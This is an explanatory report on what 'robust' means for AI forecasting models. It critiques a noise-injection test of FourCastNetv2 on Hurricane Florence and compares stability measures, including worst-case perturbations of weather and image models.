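# What it means for an AI forecasting model to be robust: stable predictions from imperfect inputs, and the rival definitions

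## What does it mean to handle imperfect inputs gracefully and predict stably?

An AI forecasting model is a computer program that predicts a future quantity, such as tomorrow's wind or next week's demand for electricity, from patterns in past records. People call such a model robust when it keeps working well in messier conditions than those it was developed in. But Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues surveyed the research in *A.I. Robustness* (2022) and found that different branches of AI interpret the word differently. This matters where forecasts guide evacuations or hospital care, because the same model can be robust in one sense and fragile in another.

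### From an initial condition to a forecast

A trained model is a function f, or predictor. It takes an input x, say this evening's temperature readings, and returns a forecast f(x), say tonight's lowest temperature. Training requires a large stock of pairs (x, y), where y is what in fact happened after x. A loss function L(f(x), y) turns each miss into a number, often the squared difference between forecast and outcome. With n pairs, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal parameters to make the average loss as small as possible:

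(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The pairs come from a training distribution, the probability distribution that determines which inputs occur, how often, and with what outcomes. A low average loss is evidence that the model predicts well on similar inputs, but much weaker evidence that it predicts well on kinds of input absent from training. The Vector Institute's *Machine Learning Robustness* calls a difference between the training data and the data a model receives afterwards "dataset shift". It is also called "distribution shift".

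A weather forecast starts from an initial condition, which is an estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere. It has to be estimated because no network of instruments measures the air everywhere at once. FourCastNetv2, a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, takes in 73 variables (winds, temperatures, pressures, humidity) on a quarter-degree grid, according to *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues, 2025). That grid has about a million points over the globe, so one initial condition contains about 75 million numbers.

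From the initial condition x₀ the model computes the atmosphere six hours later. To look further ahead, the forecaster feeds the output back in as the next input, which makes a rollout:

x₁ = f(x₀), x₂ = f(x₁), x₃ = f(x₂), and so on.

FourCastNetv2 takes fourteen steps to forecast 84 hours ahead. It is deterministic, so the same input always yields the same output, and any difference between two of its rollouts comes from a difference in x₀. A fault in x₀ passes through every later step and can grow, shrink or persist.

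Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reanalysis by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts that goes back to 1940. A reanalysis combines old observations with a physical model to reconstruct past weather as a complete and consistent record. Data in daily use are rougher. Lizerbram and colleagues mention noise and missing values, and ask whether a model trained only on the clean record still works on such data. A perturbation is any change to an input, whether by chance, by fault or on purpose.

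Numerical weather models, which predate AI models, compute a forecast from the equations of atmospheric motion. They also start from an uncertain estimate of the atmosphere's state, so forecasters run an ensemble, which is many forecasts from slightly different starting states. The spread among these forecasts is a measure of the uncertainty, and forecasters can be fairly confident when it is small.

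### Roy's definition and the older one

Lizerbram and colleagues took their definition of robustness from P. Roy's "Enhancing real-world robustness in AI", a 2024 article in the *Journal of Recent Trends in Computer Science and Engineering*. They report that Roy defined robustness as "the ability to handle such inputs gracefully and produce a stable prediction", where "such inputs" means "imperfect or unexpected inputs". The definition includes no formula or threshold for "gracefully" or "stable". This report takes the wording from their paper, which gives it without quotation marks, so some of the words may be theirs and not Roy's. They used the definition in a test of hurricane forecasts with noise in the initial condition.

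Software engineers have had their own definition for much longer. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) glossary defines robustness as the degree to which software can "function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". Ladkin (2020), in *Robustness of software*, dates the definition to 1990 or earlier and its last publication to 2017. He emphasizes the word "degree", because under this definition it makes sense to ask how robust a system is, with an answer such as "98%" or "seldom", but little sense to ask whether it is robust. Roy's definition instead calls robustness an "ability", which suggests a yes-or-no answer.

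Ladkin also separates invalid input from mistaken input. A body temperature of 50 °C in a hospital database is invalid, because no living patient has one. If a nurse measures 38 and types 36, the entry is mistaken but valid. Read strictly, the IEEE definition covers only invalid input. "Imperfect" covers both kinds, and most faults in weather data are presumably plausible but wrong numbers, like the nurse's.

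Roy's definition covers more inputs than the IEEE's but requires less of the output, because it omits "correctly". It may not derive from the IEEE's, and other writers had already omitted the word. Steve McConnell's version, reproduced in ACCU's *Quality Matters*, requires only that a robust system "continues to function". SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, part of a reference work for systems engineers, prints the IEEE wording next to two 2016 definitions that concern resistance to degradation. Those two compare a system's performance under stress with its performance in normal conditions, but don't specify whether its normal performance must be good.

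There is a decent reason to leave "correctly" out of a definition of robust forecasting. Ladkin explains that engineers can tell correct from incorrect service by writing an exact specification of what the software should do. A forecast has no such specification. Even with perfect data it misses by some amount, and nobody knows how much until the weather arrives. Unless we choose how much error to tolerate, nearly every forecast is incorrect. Leaving the word out avoids this problem, but Roy's wording, taken literally, then doesn't require the forecast to be accurate at all.

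That omission is more dangerous in machine learning than in ordinary software, which tends to fail with a crash or an error message. The textbook chapter *Robust AI* contrasts this with a demand-forecasting model that raises no error and "just starts making wildly inaccurate predictions". If the bad predictions are steady, a definition without "correctly" gives no clear ground for calling this a failure.

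The loose meaning of "robust" has caused trouble in court. *Bates v Post Office* was a 2019 English case about Horizon, the accounting system in British post offices. Courts had convicted some of the people who ran local branches after prosecutors contended that Horizon's records were right. Counsel for the Post Office called the system robust, by which he meant that it worked well in the overwhelming majority of cases and had controls to limit lasting damage in the rest. Ladkin argues that this is closer to what engineers mean by reliability. Counsel's claim left open whether Horizon had processed a given transaction correctly, and the judge found it possible that it had not.

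### A thermometer that reads two degrees too high

Suppose a town council decides each evening whether to salt the roads. It predicts the night's low by subtracting six degrees from the temperature at 6 p.m., so f(x) = x − 6, and it sends out the lorries if the forecast is 0 °C or lower. This evening the air is at 5 °C, which should give a forecast of −1 °C and salted roads. But the thermometer reads 7 °C, so the forecast is +1 °C and the council doesn't salt the roads.

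"Gracefully" and "stable" each have at least three plausible meanings, and they call for different behaviour from the council's forecaster.

| Meaning | Required behaviour when the thermometer shows 7 °C and the air is at 5 °C | Does x − 6 comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Graceful: degrade gradually | Let the error grow in step with the fault | Yes |
| Graceful: repair the input | Work out that the air is at 5 °C | No |
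| Graceful: refuse | Withhold the forecast and raise an alarm | No |
| Stable: unchanged forecast | Forecast −1 °C all the same | No |
| Stable: unchanged accuracy | Miss by no more than usual over many nights | No |
| Stable: no blow-up | Return a physically possible temperature | Yes |

Most engineers would probably think first of gradual degradation, since "graceful degradation" is a stock phrase of theirs. (The ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary *Systems and software engineering* (2017) has no entry under that name, though it defines "hard failure" as a failure that shuts the system down completely. It omits compound terms whose meaning a reader could infer from the parts.) The council's rule meets this standard in its forecast, since each degree of fault in the thermometer adds one degree to the forecast. But the decision that depends on the forecast changes abruptly, because the lorries still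 go out with a fault of one degree and stay in with a slightly larger one. The loss of quality is therefore gradual when measured in degrees but not when measured in salted roads. One of the definitions that SEBoK prints requires a system to withstand demands "without degradation", so under that definition even a gradual decline counts against robustness.

The forecaster can repair the input only by comparing it with something else. If three nearby stations read 5 °C, a program can replace the 7 with a 5 and get the forecast right. But it may sometimes change a reading that was correct. A sheltered valley can be two degrees warmer than its surroundings, and a program that adjusts readings to match nearby stations will erase that real difference every night.

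Whether software refuses an input depends on the limits someone has set. In Ladkin's hospital example, a programmer can declare that body temperature lies between 35 and 38 °C, in which case the software flags an entry of 34, or between 33 and 40 °C, in which case it accepts the same entry. A range check would never catch the council's faulty thermometer, because 7 °C is an ordinary temperature for a winter evening; only a comparison with other stations would. Refusal also fits badly with the rest of Roy's sentence, because a forecaster who withholds the forecast may have handled the bad input gracefully but has not produced any prediction, stable or not. Withholding it may still be the best result for the council if the alarm prompts someone to check the road.

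"Stable" has no settled meaning either, and Lizerbram and colleagues use it in several ways. In "stable, smoothed outputs" it describes the forecast, while in a "low and stable" error in the storm's track it describes accuracy. The 2023 paper by Bonev and colleagues that they cite for FourCastNetv2 has "stable dynamics" in its title, referring to the model's behaviour as it steps forward in time.

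The most natural-sounding definition of a stable prediction, an unchanged forecast, is also the easiest to satisfy in a useless way. A predictor that ignores the thermometer and returns 2 °C every night is perfectly stable. Better design cannot solve a second problem as long as the thermometer is the only input. On some evenings the air really is at 7 °C and the forecast should be +1 °C, but a reading of 7 °C looks the same whether the evening is warm or the thermometer is faulty. A predictor that ignores false readings of 7 °C must therefore ignore true ones too, and will be wrong on the warm evenings. Ensembles face the same conflict because they depend on forecasts that respond to small differences in the starting state. A model that always returned the same forecast would give an ensemble no spread. Lizerbram and colleagues concede something similar about FourCastNetv2, whose tendency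 to damp variation, in their view, contributes to robustness but may also suppress its sensitivity to finer features.

Unchanged accuracy is a different requirement, as a single night can show. Say the temperature falls to exactly 0 °C. The forecast of −1 °C from a sound thermometer would have been one degree too low, and the forecast of +1 °C from the faulty one is one degree too high. The size of the error is the same although the forecast has moved by two degrees, across the freezing point. Over a whole winter such luck runs out. If the forecasts from a sound thermometer have errors e that average zero, a constant offset of two degrees changes the mean squared error to

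E[(e + 2)²] = E[e²] + 4,

so the council's rule fails. The implication does hold in the other direction. A fault in the instrument leaves the actual weather alone, and a forecast that does not change will therefore miss by just as much as before. The always-2 °C predictor has unchanged accuracy too, at whatever poor level it began.

The weakest meaning of "stable" is that the output does not blow up. This is a serious requirement for a rollout, but it places almost no restriction on a one-step rule like the council's. If each step of a rollout enlarges any deviation by half, the thermometer's two-degree error grows to about 584 degrees after fourteen steps. If each step halves the deviation instead, about a ten-thousandth of a degree remains. The second model never blows up, but it erases true two-degree differences along with false ones. Blow-up also happens in practice. When Lizerbram and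 colleagues gave their added noise a non-zero average, a fault much like the thermometer's, the forecasts became nonsensical within a few steps.

Some of these meanings are compatible. A forecaster who repairs the reading also keeps the forecast and its accuracy unchanged. Others are incompatible, since a forecast that gradually worsens does not stay unchanged. The choice of meaning can decide whether a real model succeeds or fails. Lizerbram and colleagues count it in FourCastNetv2's favour that it produced coherent weather from starting states made entirely of random numbers. This is a success if "stable" means that the output does not blow up, but a failure if "gracefully" means refusing an input that describes no possible atmosphere. The smoothness of the output would also make that failure harder to notice.

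## How was this definition tested on a hurricane forecast?

Lizerbram and colleagues at San Diego State University tested FourCastNetv2 by altering its initial condition in two ways. In one experiment, they added random noise to the real state of the atmosphere during Hurricane Florence in September 2018. In the other, they replaced the real state with random numbers. The noisy state represents the "imperfect" inputs in Roy's definition, and the random numbers represent the "unexpected" ones. They used the model as supplied by NVIDIA, without retraining.

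### One storm and seven levels of noise

Florence was a Category 3 hurricane on 12 September, two days before it made landfall in North Carolina, according to National Geographic's *What Forecasters Got Right and Wrong About Florence* (2018). The test forecasts start at 00:00 UTC on 13 September and run for 84 hours, so landfall comes near the middle of the forecast period.

Khadir, Stevenson and colleagues (2025), in *Democracy of AI numerical weather model*, had already forecast Florence from undamaged data, and the two papers share three authors. They chose a storm from 2018 because the developers kept that year out of the training data, so the model could not have memorized the storm's path. They also note that NVIDIA has not released FourCastNetv2's training specifications, though an NVIDIA model card for a version of FourCastNet lists 1979 to 2017 for training and 2018 for evaluation.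 In their comparison, the original FourCastNet strayed far from the true track after landfall, while FourCastNetv2 stayed close to it. Lizerbram and colleagues therefore used a storm that FourCastNetv2 forecasts well from clean input. This makes any damage from the noise easy to see, but the test does not show how noise affects storms that the model already forecasts badly.

Eight of the model's 73 variables belong to a single layer, among them sea-level pressure and the winds near the ground. Five others (temperature, humidity, two wind components and the height of the pressure surface) repeat at 13 levels of the atmosphere, and 8 + 5 × 13 = 73. For each variable x at each grid point L, the authors replaced the true value with

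x̃_L = x_L + ξ_L, where ξ_L ~ N(±αμ, βσ).

Here μ and σ are the variable's mean and standard deviation, and ξ is a random draw from a bell curve with mean ±αμ and standard deviation βσ. So β sets the random scatter, and α sets the constant offset, or bias. Each of the two could be 0, 2, 5, 10, 20, 35 or 50%. Every variable got a separate draw at every grid point, so the error at one point is unrelated to the error at the next.

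Every test with a bias (α) went wrong, so the main results use α = 0, and "20% noise" means β = 0.2. Each noise level had 30 runs, each with fresh random numbers. Since FourCastNetv2 is deterministic, the runs at 0% noise must be identical, so the evidence is one clean forecast and 180 noisy ones.

To score a track, they located the eye of the storm at the point of lowest sea-level pressure and compared it with the eye in ERA5. The mean trajectory error is

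MTE = (1/T) Σ d(ĉₜ, cₜ),

where ĉₜ is the predicted position at time step t, cₜ the true one, d the distance between them in kilometres, and T the number of time steps (15, counting the start).

The MTE measures accuracy, not how far the noise moves the track. Tracks forecast from clean and noisy inputs can miss the true track by the same amount on opposite sides, like the council's forecasts of −1 °C and +1 °C. The experiment therefore mostly tests "stable" in the sense of unchanged accuracy.

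### Good tracks, weak storms

With up to 10% noise, the track error stays low, about the same as in the clean forecast. It starts to rise at 20%, and the paper describes its growth beyond that level as sharp. Even at 50% noise, the predicted storm generally moves in the right direction. The paper sets no limit in kilometres beyond which a track would count as inaccurate.

Their summary that the model gives accurate paths under "moderate" noise is right only if "moderate" means something like 10%. Elsewhere they class 20% as moderate, but they also report that the error has already increased significantly at that level.

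The MTE also weights every hour of the forecast equally, although errors around landfall are probably the worst for anyone planning an evacuation. In the median run at 20% noise, the track starts and ends in the right place but is displaced in the middle, roughly when Florence came ashore.

FourCastNetv2 underestimated Florence's strength at every noise level, including none. It predicted too high a pressure near the eye, and a hurricane is weaker when its central pressure is higher. It also made the storm fade too early. A test that only compares noisy forecasts with the clean one would miss the error in strength, because the clean forecast has it too. Lizerbram and colleagues point to similar results for other AI models, which tracked Storm Ciarán in 2023 and that year's western Pacific cyclones well but made them too weak. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane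 forecasts* likewise reports good tracks alongside physical limitations.

The real shortfall in strength may be larger than the measured one, because the experiment uses ERA5 as the truth, and ERA5 probably flattens the centre of the storm somewhat. Its grid cells are about 31 km wide, which is comparable to the eye of many hurricanes. The Climate Data Guide's *ERA5 atmospheric reanalysis* does cite Florence as a storm that ERA5 represents better than its predecessor did, because of its finer resolution.

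The paper also compares predicted and true sea-level pressure point by point. Sea-level pressure averages about 1,010 hectopascals (hPa). Over the whole globe, 99% of the errors after 84 hours fell within ±7.5 hPa for noise of up to 20%, and within ±15 hPa for 50% noise. The axes of the paper's histograms end at the same values, so these ranges look like round upper bounds. If so, they could hide a real difference between 0% and 20% noise.

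The spread of these errors grew during the forecast when there was little noise, as one would expect, but shrank when the noise was 20% or more. The paper concludes that the model "actively reduces forecast error under significant noise". That wording seems too strong, because the error at the start of the forecast is the noise itself, and almost any smoothing of the map removes some of it.

At the end of the forecast, the runs with 50% noise still had a wider range of errors than the runs with less noise. Averages can mislead here too, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In the region around Florence, the average pressure error ended near zero at 50% noise but grew steadily at 0 to 20%, which would make the noisiest input appear to give the best forecast.

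### Starting from random numbers

In the second experiment, every starting value came from one of four probability distributions (normal, lognormal, uniform or chi-squared), scaled to match ERA5. Within 84 hours the model had turned all four starts into smooth, coherent maps of sea-level pressure. Most of the other variables also became smooth.

The pressure errors, measured against the real weather, also shrank and settled around zero. This can't be forecasting skill, because the random starting numbers contained no information about that week's weather. Any map of ordinary-looking weather would be closer to the truth than random numbers are.

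Surface pressure and relative humidity at the 100 hPa level, high in the atmosphere, behaved differently. Surface pressure kept most of its initial randomness. Humidity formed coherent patterns but included physically impossible negative values left over from the start.

The noisy surface pressure is a serious flaw because the forecast's map of sea-level pressure is smooth. The two pressures differ over land, where the ground is higher than the sea, but they are practically the same over the ocean, so the two maps are inconsistent over most of the planet.

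The paper suggests clamping variables to their physical limits, for instance by keeping relative humidity between 0 and 100%. That would remove impossible values, but a humidity of −20% that becomes 0% is still unrelated to how moist the air is.

### A 2% bias is a very large fault

The forecasts with biased noise collapsed almost at once, whereas NVIDIA's *Modulus Checkpoints* (2023) describes rollouts with this architecture that stay stable for a simulated year, or 1,460 steps. The biases were far larger than the random errors, so the experiment doesn't show that FourCastNetv2 tolerates random errors but not systematic ones.

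The formula scales the noise by the variable's standard deviation but the bias by its mean. For sea-level pressure these are very different numbers. Training material from ECMWF, the European centre that produces ERA5, gives a typical range of 950 to 1,050 hPa. If that range covers six to eight standard deviations, as it roughly would for a bell curve, one standard deviation is 12 to 17 hPa. Taking 14 hPa, and a mean of 1,010 hPa, gives these approximate sizes:

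| Setting | Typical size of the random noise (hPa) | Size of the bias (hPa) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3 | 20 |
| 5% | 0.7 | 51 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 101 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 202 |
| 35% | 4.9 | 354 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 505 |

At the same percentage, the bias is about 72 times as large as the noise. Even the smallest bias is nearly three times the typical size of the largest noise, and it shifts the value at every point on the globe in the same direction.

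Surface pressure is essentially the weight of the air overhead, so raising it by 2% everywhere is equivalent to giving the planet 2% more atmosphere. A range check would miss this bias at most grid points, as it would miss the thermometer's much milder fault, but a check on the global average would catch it.

A percentage of the mean is also an odd unit for a bias, because the size of the bias then depends on where zero is on the scale. An average temperature of 288 kelvin is the same as 15 °C, but a 2% bias is almost 6 degrees if calculated in kelvin and 0.3 degrees if calculated in Celsius. For a wind component that averages close to zero, even a 50% bias changes the values very little.

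Lizerbram and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the collapse. Before a forecast, the software standardizes each variable, as Khadir and colleagues describe, by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, both computed in advance from the training data. A biased input then becomes

(x + αμ − μ)/σ = (x − μ)/σ + αμ/σ.

With the figures above, a 2% bias shifts the standardized pressure by 1.4 everywhere, and a 50% bias shifts it by 36. The training data contained no such inputs, and the offset could grow as it passes through the network's layers. The forecasts from random starts fit this explanation, because they did not explode. The random starts were not possible weather, but they had been scaled to match ERA5, so their standardized values should have been centred near zero.

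A fair comparison would set the bias as a fraction of σ too, which for sea-level pressure means offsets of about 0.3 to 7 hPa. Until someone runs that test, we won't know whether FourCastNetv2 can handle the size of bias a faulty instrument might cause.

### Does the model "prove robust"?

Lizerbram and colleagues conclude, with caveats about storm strength and physical realism, that FourCastNetv2 "proves robust" when judged by its performance under imperfect initial conditions. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that independent noise of up to 10% made little difference to the average track error for one well-forecast storm.

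The 180 noisy forecasts provide little evidence about other storms, because they all start from the same hour of the same hurricane. Thirty repeats show only how much the result depends on the random draw of noise. A hurricane near a point where its possible paths diverge might respond to noise quite differently.

Independent noise is also unusually easy to remove, because it mostly cancels when a model combines neighbouring points. At Florence's latitude, an area 500 km across contains about 400 grid points. Averaging over n points divides independent noise by √n, here about 20, so noise at the 50% level leaves an error of only 2.5% of a standard deviation in the area's average. Real errors in an initial condition tend to extend over whole regions, and averaging would not reduce a 10% error shared by the whole area.

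The shape of an error matters in other AI models. Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, studied twelve cyclones with an AI model called FuXi. They searched for the change to the initial winds and temperatures, within a fixed size limit, that would most alter the forecast around the storm five days later. These changes grew faster than random ones, both in FuXi and in a conventional weather model. A model could therefore pass a test with random noise and still be vulnerable to an error of the same size but a different shape.

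Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2025), in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, come closer to testing FourCastNetv2, because one of their three models has the same architecture. They compared four ways of perturbing the initial condition, including random noise that varies smoothly from place to place and bred vectors, which are error patterns that have already grown in the model's own forecasts. They chose a scale of 35% for the smooth noise but only 3.5% for one version of the bred vectors. A second version, which applies extra scaling, stayed at 35%, so the percentages depend partly on how each method defines the scale. A noise percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the pattern of the noise.

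Their main result was that the choice of model affected the quality of the ensembles more than the choice of perturbation did, which is some reason not to give the pattern too much weight. But all four methods produce errors that extend across neighbouring points, so the comparison doesn't cover independent noise.

*An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) reports some encouraging evidence from an experiment that fed temperature data with spatially connected errors into three AI models, including FourCastNetv2. From about day 30, the errors in the models' winds were lower than in runs without the added data. So FourCastNetv2 can use imperfect data with a more realistic error pattern. But the experiment tested global winds over many weeks, not where a hurricane will come ashore.

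The test also lacked a comparison model. The track error may have stayed flat up to 10% noise because errors of that kind matter little over 84 hours, or because FourCastNetv2 fails to amplify them as the atmosphere would. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, found that none of the AI models they tested reproduced the rapid growth of tiny errors in a physically consistent way. Running a numerical weather model from the same noisy starts would help show which explanation is right.

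The question matters for the authors' suggestion that slightly perturbed FourCastNetv2 forecasts could form an ensemble. *Huge ensembles* built one on this architecture, with 7,424 forecasts for each day of summer 2023. It used bred vectors to perturb the starting states, along with several separately trained copies of the model.

Lizerbram and colleagues propose to repeat their test on other storms and other AI models, including models with physical laws built in. They also want to test partial or interpolated data; in all their noise runs, the model received a value for every variable at every grid point. Zhu and An (2026) have already examined another model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, in *How Initial Perturbations Affect AI-Driven Tropical Cyclone Predictions?* They start from the view that AI weather models often struggle with robustness.

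## How is stability under perturbed inputs defined and measured?

To test whether a forecasting model is stable, researchers must specify how far the forecast may move, and under which perturbations. They have several formulas for this, all of which use a measure of perturbation size. If the predictor receives x + δ instead of x, then δ is the perturbation and ‖δ‖ is its size. Tocchetti and colleagues list three common measures. The L0 size is the number of input values that have changed, the L2 size is the straight-line distance between x and x + δ, and the L∞ size is the largest change to any single value. These can differ greatly in a weather model. If each of FourCastNetv2's 75 million input values is off by 0.1 standard deviations, the L∞ size is 0.1 but the L2 size is about 866.

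### Four formulas for one thermometer

A predictor is locally stable at an input x if

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ t for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ e,

so that no perturbation up to size e moves the forecast by more than t. The property is local because it concerns a single input, and a model may have it for Monday's weather but not for Tuesday's. The true outcome y does not appear in the formula, so a forecaster can check local stability before the weather arrives.

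The average-case version drops "for every" and gives δ a probability distribution, usually some kind of random noise. The measure is then the chance that the forecast moves by more than t,

P(‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ > t),

or sometimes the average distance it moves. The outcome y is absent here too. Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, connect the two versions for classifiers, which are predictors that return a category instead of a number. They start from the probability that a random perturbation leaves the answer unchanged. Requiring this probability to equal 1 gives the "for every" version, under mild conditions, and using the probability itself as a score gives the average-case one.

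The Lipschitz constant extends local stability to all inputs at once. It is the smallest number K for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

If K is 3, no perturbation can change the forecast by more than three times the perturbation's size, so the predictor is locally stable at every input with t = 3e. This bound, which again doesn't depend on y, is conservative because one sensitive region of the input space determines K for all the others. In a rollout, the bounds for each step also multiply. If K is 1.5, the bound after fourteen steps is about 292 times the original perturbation, even if no actual perturbation grows that much.

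Work on adversarial robustness generally uses the worst-case loss:

max L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ e.

This is the largest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause, and researchers usually average it over many pairs (x, y). Computing it requires the true outcome.

The formula keeps y fixed while x changes. This is right for a faulty thermometer, because a wrong reading doesn't affect the night's weather. If δ stood for a real change in the air, keeping y fixed would be wrong, because the outcome would change too. In *Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) handled this problem in chemistry by shifting the atoms of simulated methane molecules by about 1% and rerunning a quantum-mechanical program to get the correct energy for the new positions. Nobody can rerun the real atmosphere this way. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation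 Forecast Interventions* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of change by looking for perturbations that represent plausible variations of the atmosphere rather than adversarial ones that exploit artefacts of the model.

The table shows how the four measures differ by comparing the rule x − 6 with the predictor that returns 2 °C every night. It uses the council's evening again, with the air at 5 °C and an assumed overnight low of −1 °C.

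| Measure | Needs the true outcome? | x − 6 | Always 2 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local stability: largest movement for faults up to 2 °C | No | 2 °C | 0 °C |
| Average case: chance of moving more than 1 °C under bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1 °C | No | 32% | 0% |
| Lipschitz constant | No | 1 | 0 |
| Worst-case loss: largest absolute error for faults up to 2 °C | Yes | 2 °C | 3 °C |

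The constant predictor gets a perfect score on every measure except the one that includes y. Tibo and colleagues accept this and postulate that a constant classifier is always maximally robust, because they treat robustness and accuracy as separate goals.

### Damaged images and flipping answers

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, had already separated stability from accuracy in image recognition. Adversarial examples had become so popular a subject by then, they noted, that "robustness" often meant only the adversarial kind. They proposed two average-case measures:

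corruption robustness = E[P(f(c(x)) = y)]

perturbation robustness = E[P(f(p(x)) = f(x))]

Here c is a random form of damage, p is a random slight change, and E is the average over them. The formulas differ mainly in what is to the right of the equals sign. A classifier has to give the correct answer for a damaged image, but for a slightly changed image it only has to repeat the answer it gave for the original.

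They built a benchmark for each measure from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The corruption benchmark has 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, snow and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. A network's score is its error rate divided by that of AlexNet, an older network, so lower is better. The perturbation benchmark consists of short sequences in which a photograph gradually tilts, brightens or slides sideways a pixel at a time. Its score depends on how often the network's answer changes from one frame to the next. For sequences of random noise, where the frames have no natural order, they compared each frame with the clean image instead. ResNet-18, a widely used network, changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time when the photograph was only growing or shrinking slightly.

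Networks ranked differently on the two benchmarks. The VGG networks made more errors than the ResNets on damaged images, but some were at least as steady on slightly changed ones. Batch normalization reduced VGG-19's corruption score from 88.9% to 81.6% of AlexNet's errors, but made its answers flip more often. Hendrycks and Dietterich don't think one kind of robustness has to come at the expense of the other. Moving from ResNet-50 to a larger network, ResNeXt-101, lowered the corruption score from 76.7% to 62.2% and the flip rate from 58.0% to 43.2%.

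They also measured how much accuracy a network loses when the images are damaged, which is closer to "stable" in the sense of unchanged accuracy. ResNet-50 made far fewer errors than AlexNet on both clean and damaged images, but damage increased its errors slightly more, by 105% of the increase for AlexNet.

Their formula for adversarial robustness takes the minimum of P(f(x + δ) = y) over small δ. As printed, the same δ applies to every image. The usual version lets δ differ from image to image, which can lower the measured accuracy but never raise it. Their results also show that a training method can improve average-case stability without protecting against the worst case. Adversarial Logit Pairing, which was meant to defend against adversarial examples, had already failed against stronger attacks, but it reduced the chance of a prediction flip under ordinary perturbations by 41% on a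 version of the benchmark with small images.

In these terms, the Florence noise test was a corruption test, because it scored each track against the true one. A flip test for a numerical forecast would need a rule for what counts as a flip, because almost any perturbation changes the later decimal places. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, suggest counting the output as changed if it moves by more than a chosen threshold, which is the t in the average-case formula.

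### Why random noise understates the worst case

Consider a linear predictor that gives the same weight w to each of its d inputs:

f(x) = w(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d).

Let every input change by either +e or −e. In the worst case all the changes have the same sign, and the output moves by wde. If a coin toss decides each sign, most of the changes cancel. The sum of d independent changes of ±e has a mean of zero and a variance of de², so the output typically moves by about we√d. The ratio of the two movements is

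wde / (we√d) = √d.

With d = 1,000,000, the ratio is 1,000. Suppose the predictor averages a million temperature readings, so that w is one millionth, and every reading is wrong by 0.1 °C. The worst perturbation then moves the average by 0.1 °C, while a random one typically moves it by 0.0001 °C.

Repeating the random test does not help much, because a random perturbation would have to land ten standard deviations from the mean to do even 1% of the worst possible damage. The probability of that is less than one in 10²². Such a perturbation may still be very simple. For this predictor, the worst one is a constant offset, like the bias in the Florence test.

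The ratio of worst-case to random error depends partly on the weights and partly on how the experimenter measures the perturbation's size. If the perturbation to each input is limited separately, the ratio is Σ|wᵢ| / √(Σwᵢ²). This equals √d only when all the weights have the same size, and falls to 1 when a single input matters. A forecast for Florence presumably depends mostly on the air near the storm. If 400 grid points with 73 variables each mattered equally and nothing else did, the ratio would be about 171, compared with about 8,700 for the whole globe. If the limit is instead on the perturbation's L2 size, the ratio is √d whatever the weights are, because the worst perturbation can concentrate on the inputs that matter most.

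A neural network is not linear, but for small perturbations a smooth function behaves almost as if it were:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ,

where the gradient ∇f(x) takes the place of the weights. Scher and Trügler describe a disagreement about why adversarial examples exist. Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2014 that they are extremely improbable inputs, while Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2015 that they come from the near-linearity of neural networks. In the linear example both descriptions hold, since the harmful perturbation exists because the predictor is linear and independent noise almost never finds it. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a related result, that for some simple datasets a classifier with any errors at all must have adversarial perturbations whose size shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

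The argument also implies that the gap should narrow when a model has few inputs, and Zhang and colleagues give two examples of this outside weather. In a model of air flow around a wing, they perturbed only the coordinates of points on the surface. The error generally stayed below 10% with random changes and reached up to 20% with chosen ones, a much smaller difference than √d could produce in a model with millions of inputs. The other example is a physics model with temperature as its only input. At some temperatures, random noise caused larger errors than the perturbation chosen with the gradient. A single input can only be raised or lowered, and the gradient can point the wrong way if the perturbation is large enough to leave the region where the straight-line approximation holds.

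### Worst-case results on weather models

Zhang and colleagues also made the cleanest comparison on a weather model. They tested the first FourCastNet, which forecasts 20 variables and preceded FourCastNetv2. They moved the input values up or down by 0.05, or roughly 5%, choosing the directions at random in one test and from the model's gradient in the other, so the perturbations differed only in direction. The wind map predicted from randomly perturbed inputs resembled the forecast from clean data. The gradient-based perturbation produced wind patterns that did not occur and clearly increased the overall error.

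FourCastNet dates from 2022, so the result does not show how newer models behave. Zhang and colleagues overstate the contrast when they call such failures "completely unseen in classical methods". Numerical weather models are also sensitive to well-chosen perturbations, and forecasters have used this sensitivity for decades to build ensembles.

In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the same older model. They point out that its developers had added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 and found that the average of the resulting forecasts stayed close to the unperturbed one. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because averaging cancels much of the movement in the individual forecasts. In their own experiment, a deliberately chosen perturbation made the 24-hour temperature forecast closer to a map for 120 hours ahead than to the true map for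 24 hours ahead.

They conclude that weather models are "inherently non-robust to arbitrary perturbations", but this first experiment set no limit on the size of δ. One could therefore replace today's atmosphere with the atmosphere of four days later, and a perfect model would produce the 120-hour map as its 24-hour forecast. They concede that a meteorologist would readily notice such an unrestricted change. Their restricted tests are more informative. Changing only the temperature field still altered the forecast considerably, and changing values only over South America considerably altered the forecast within that region.

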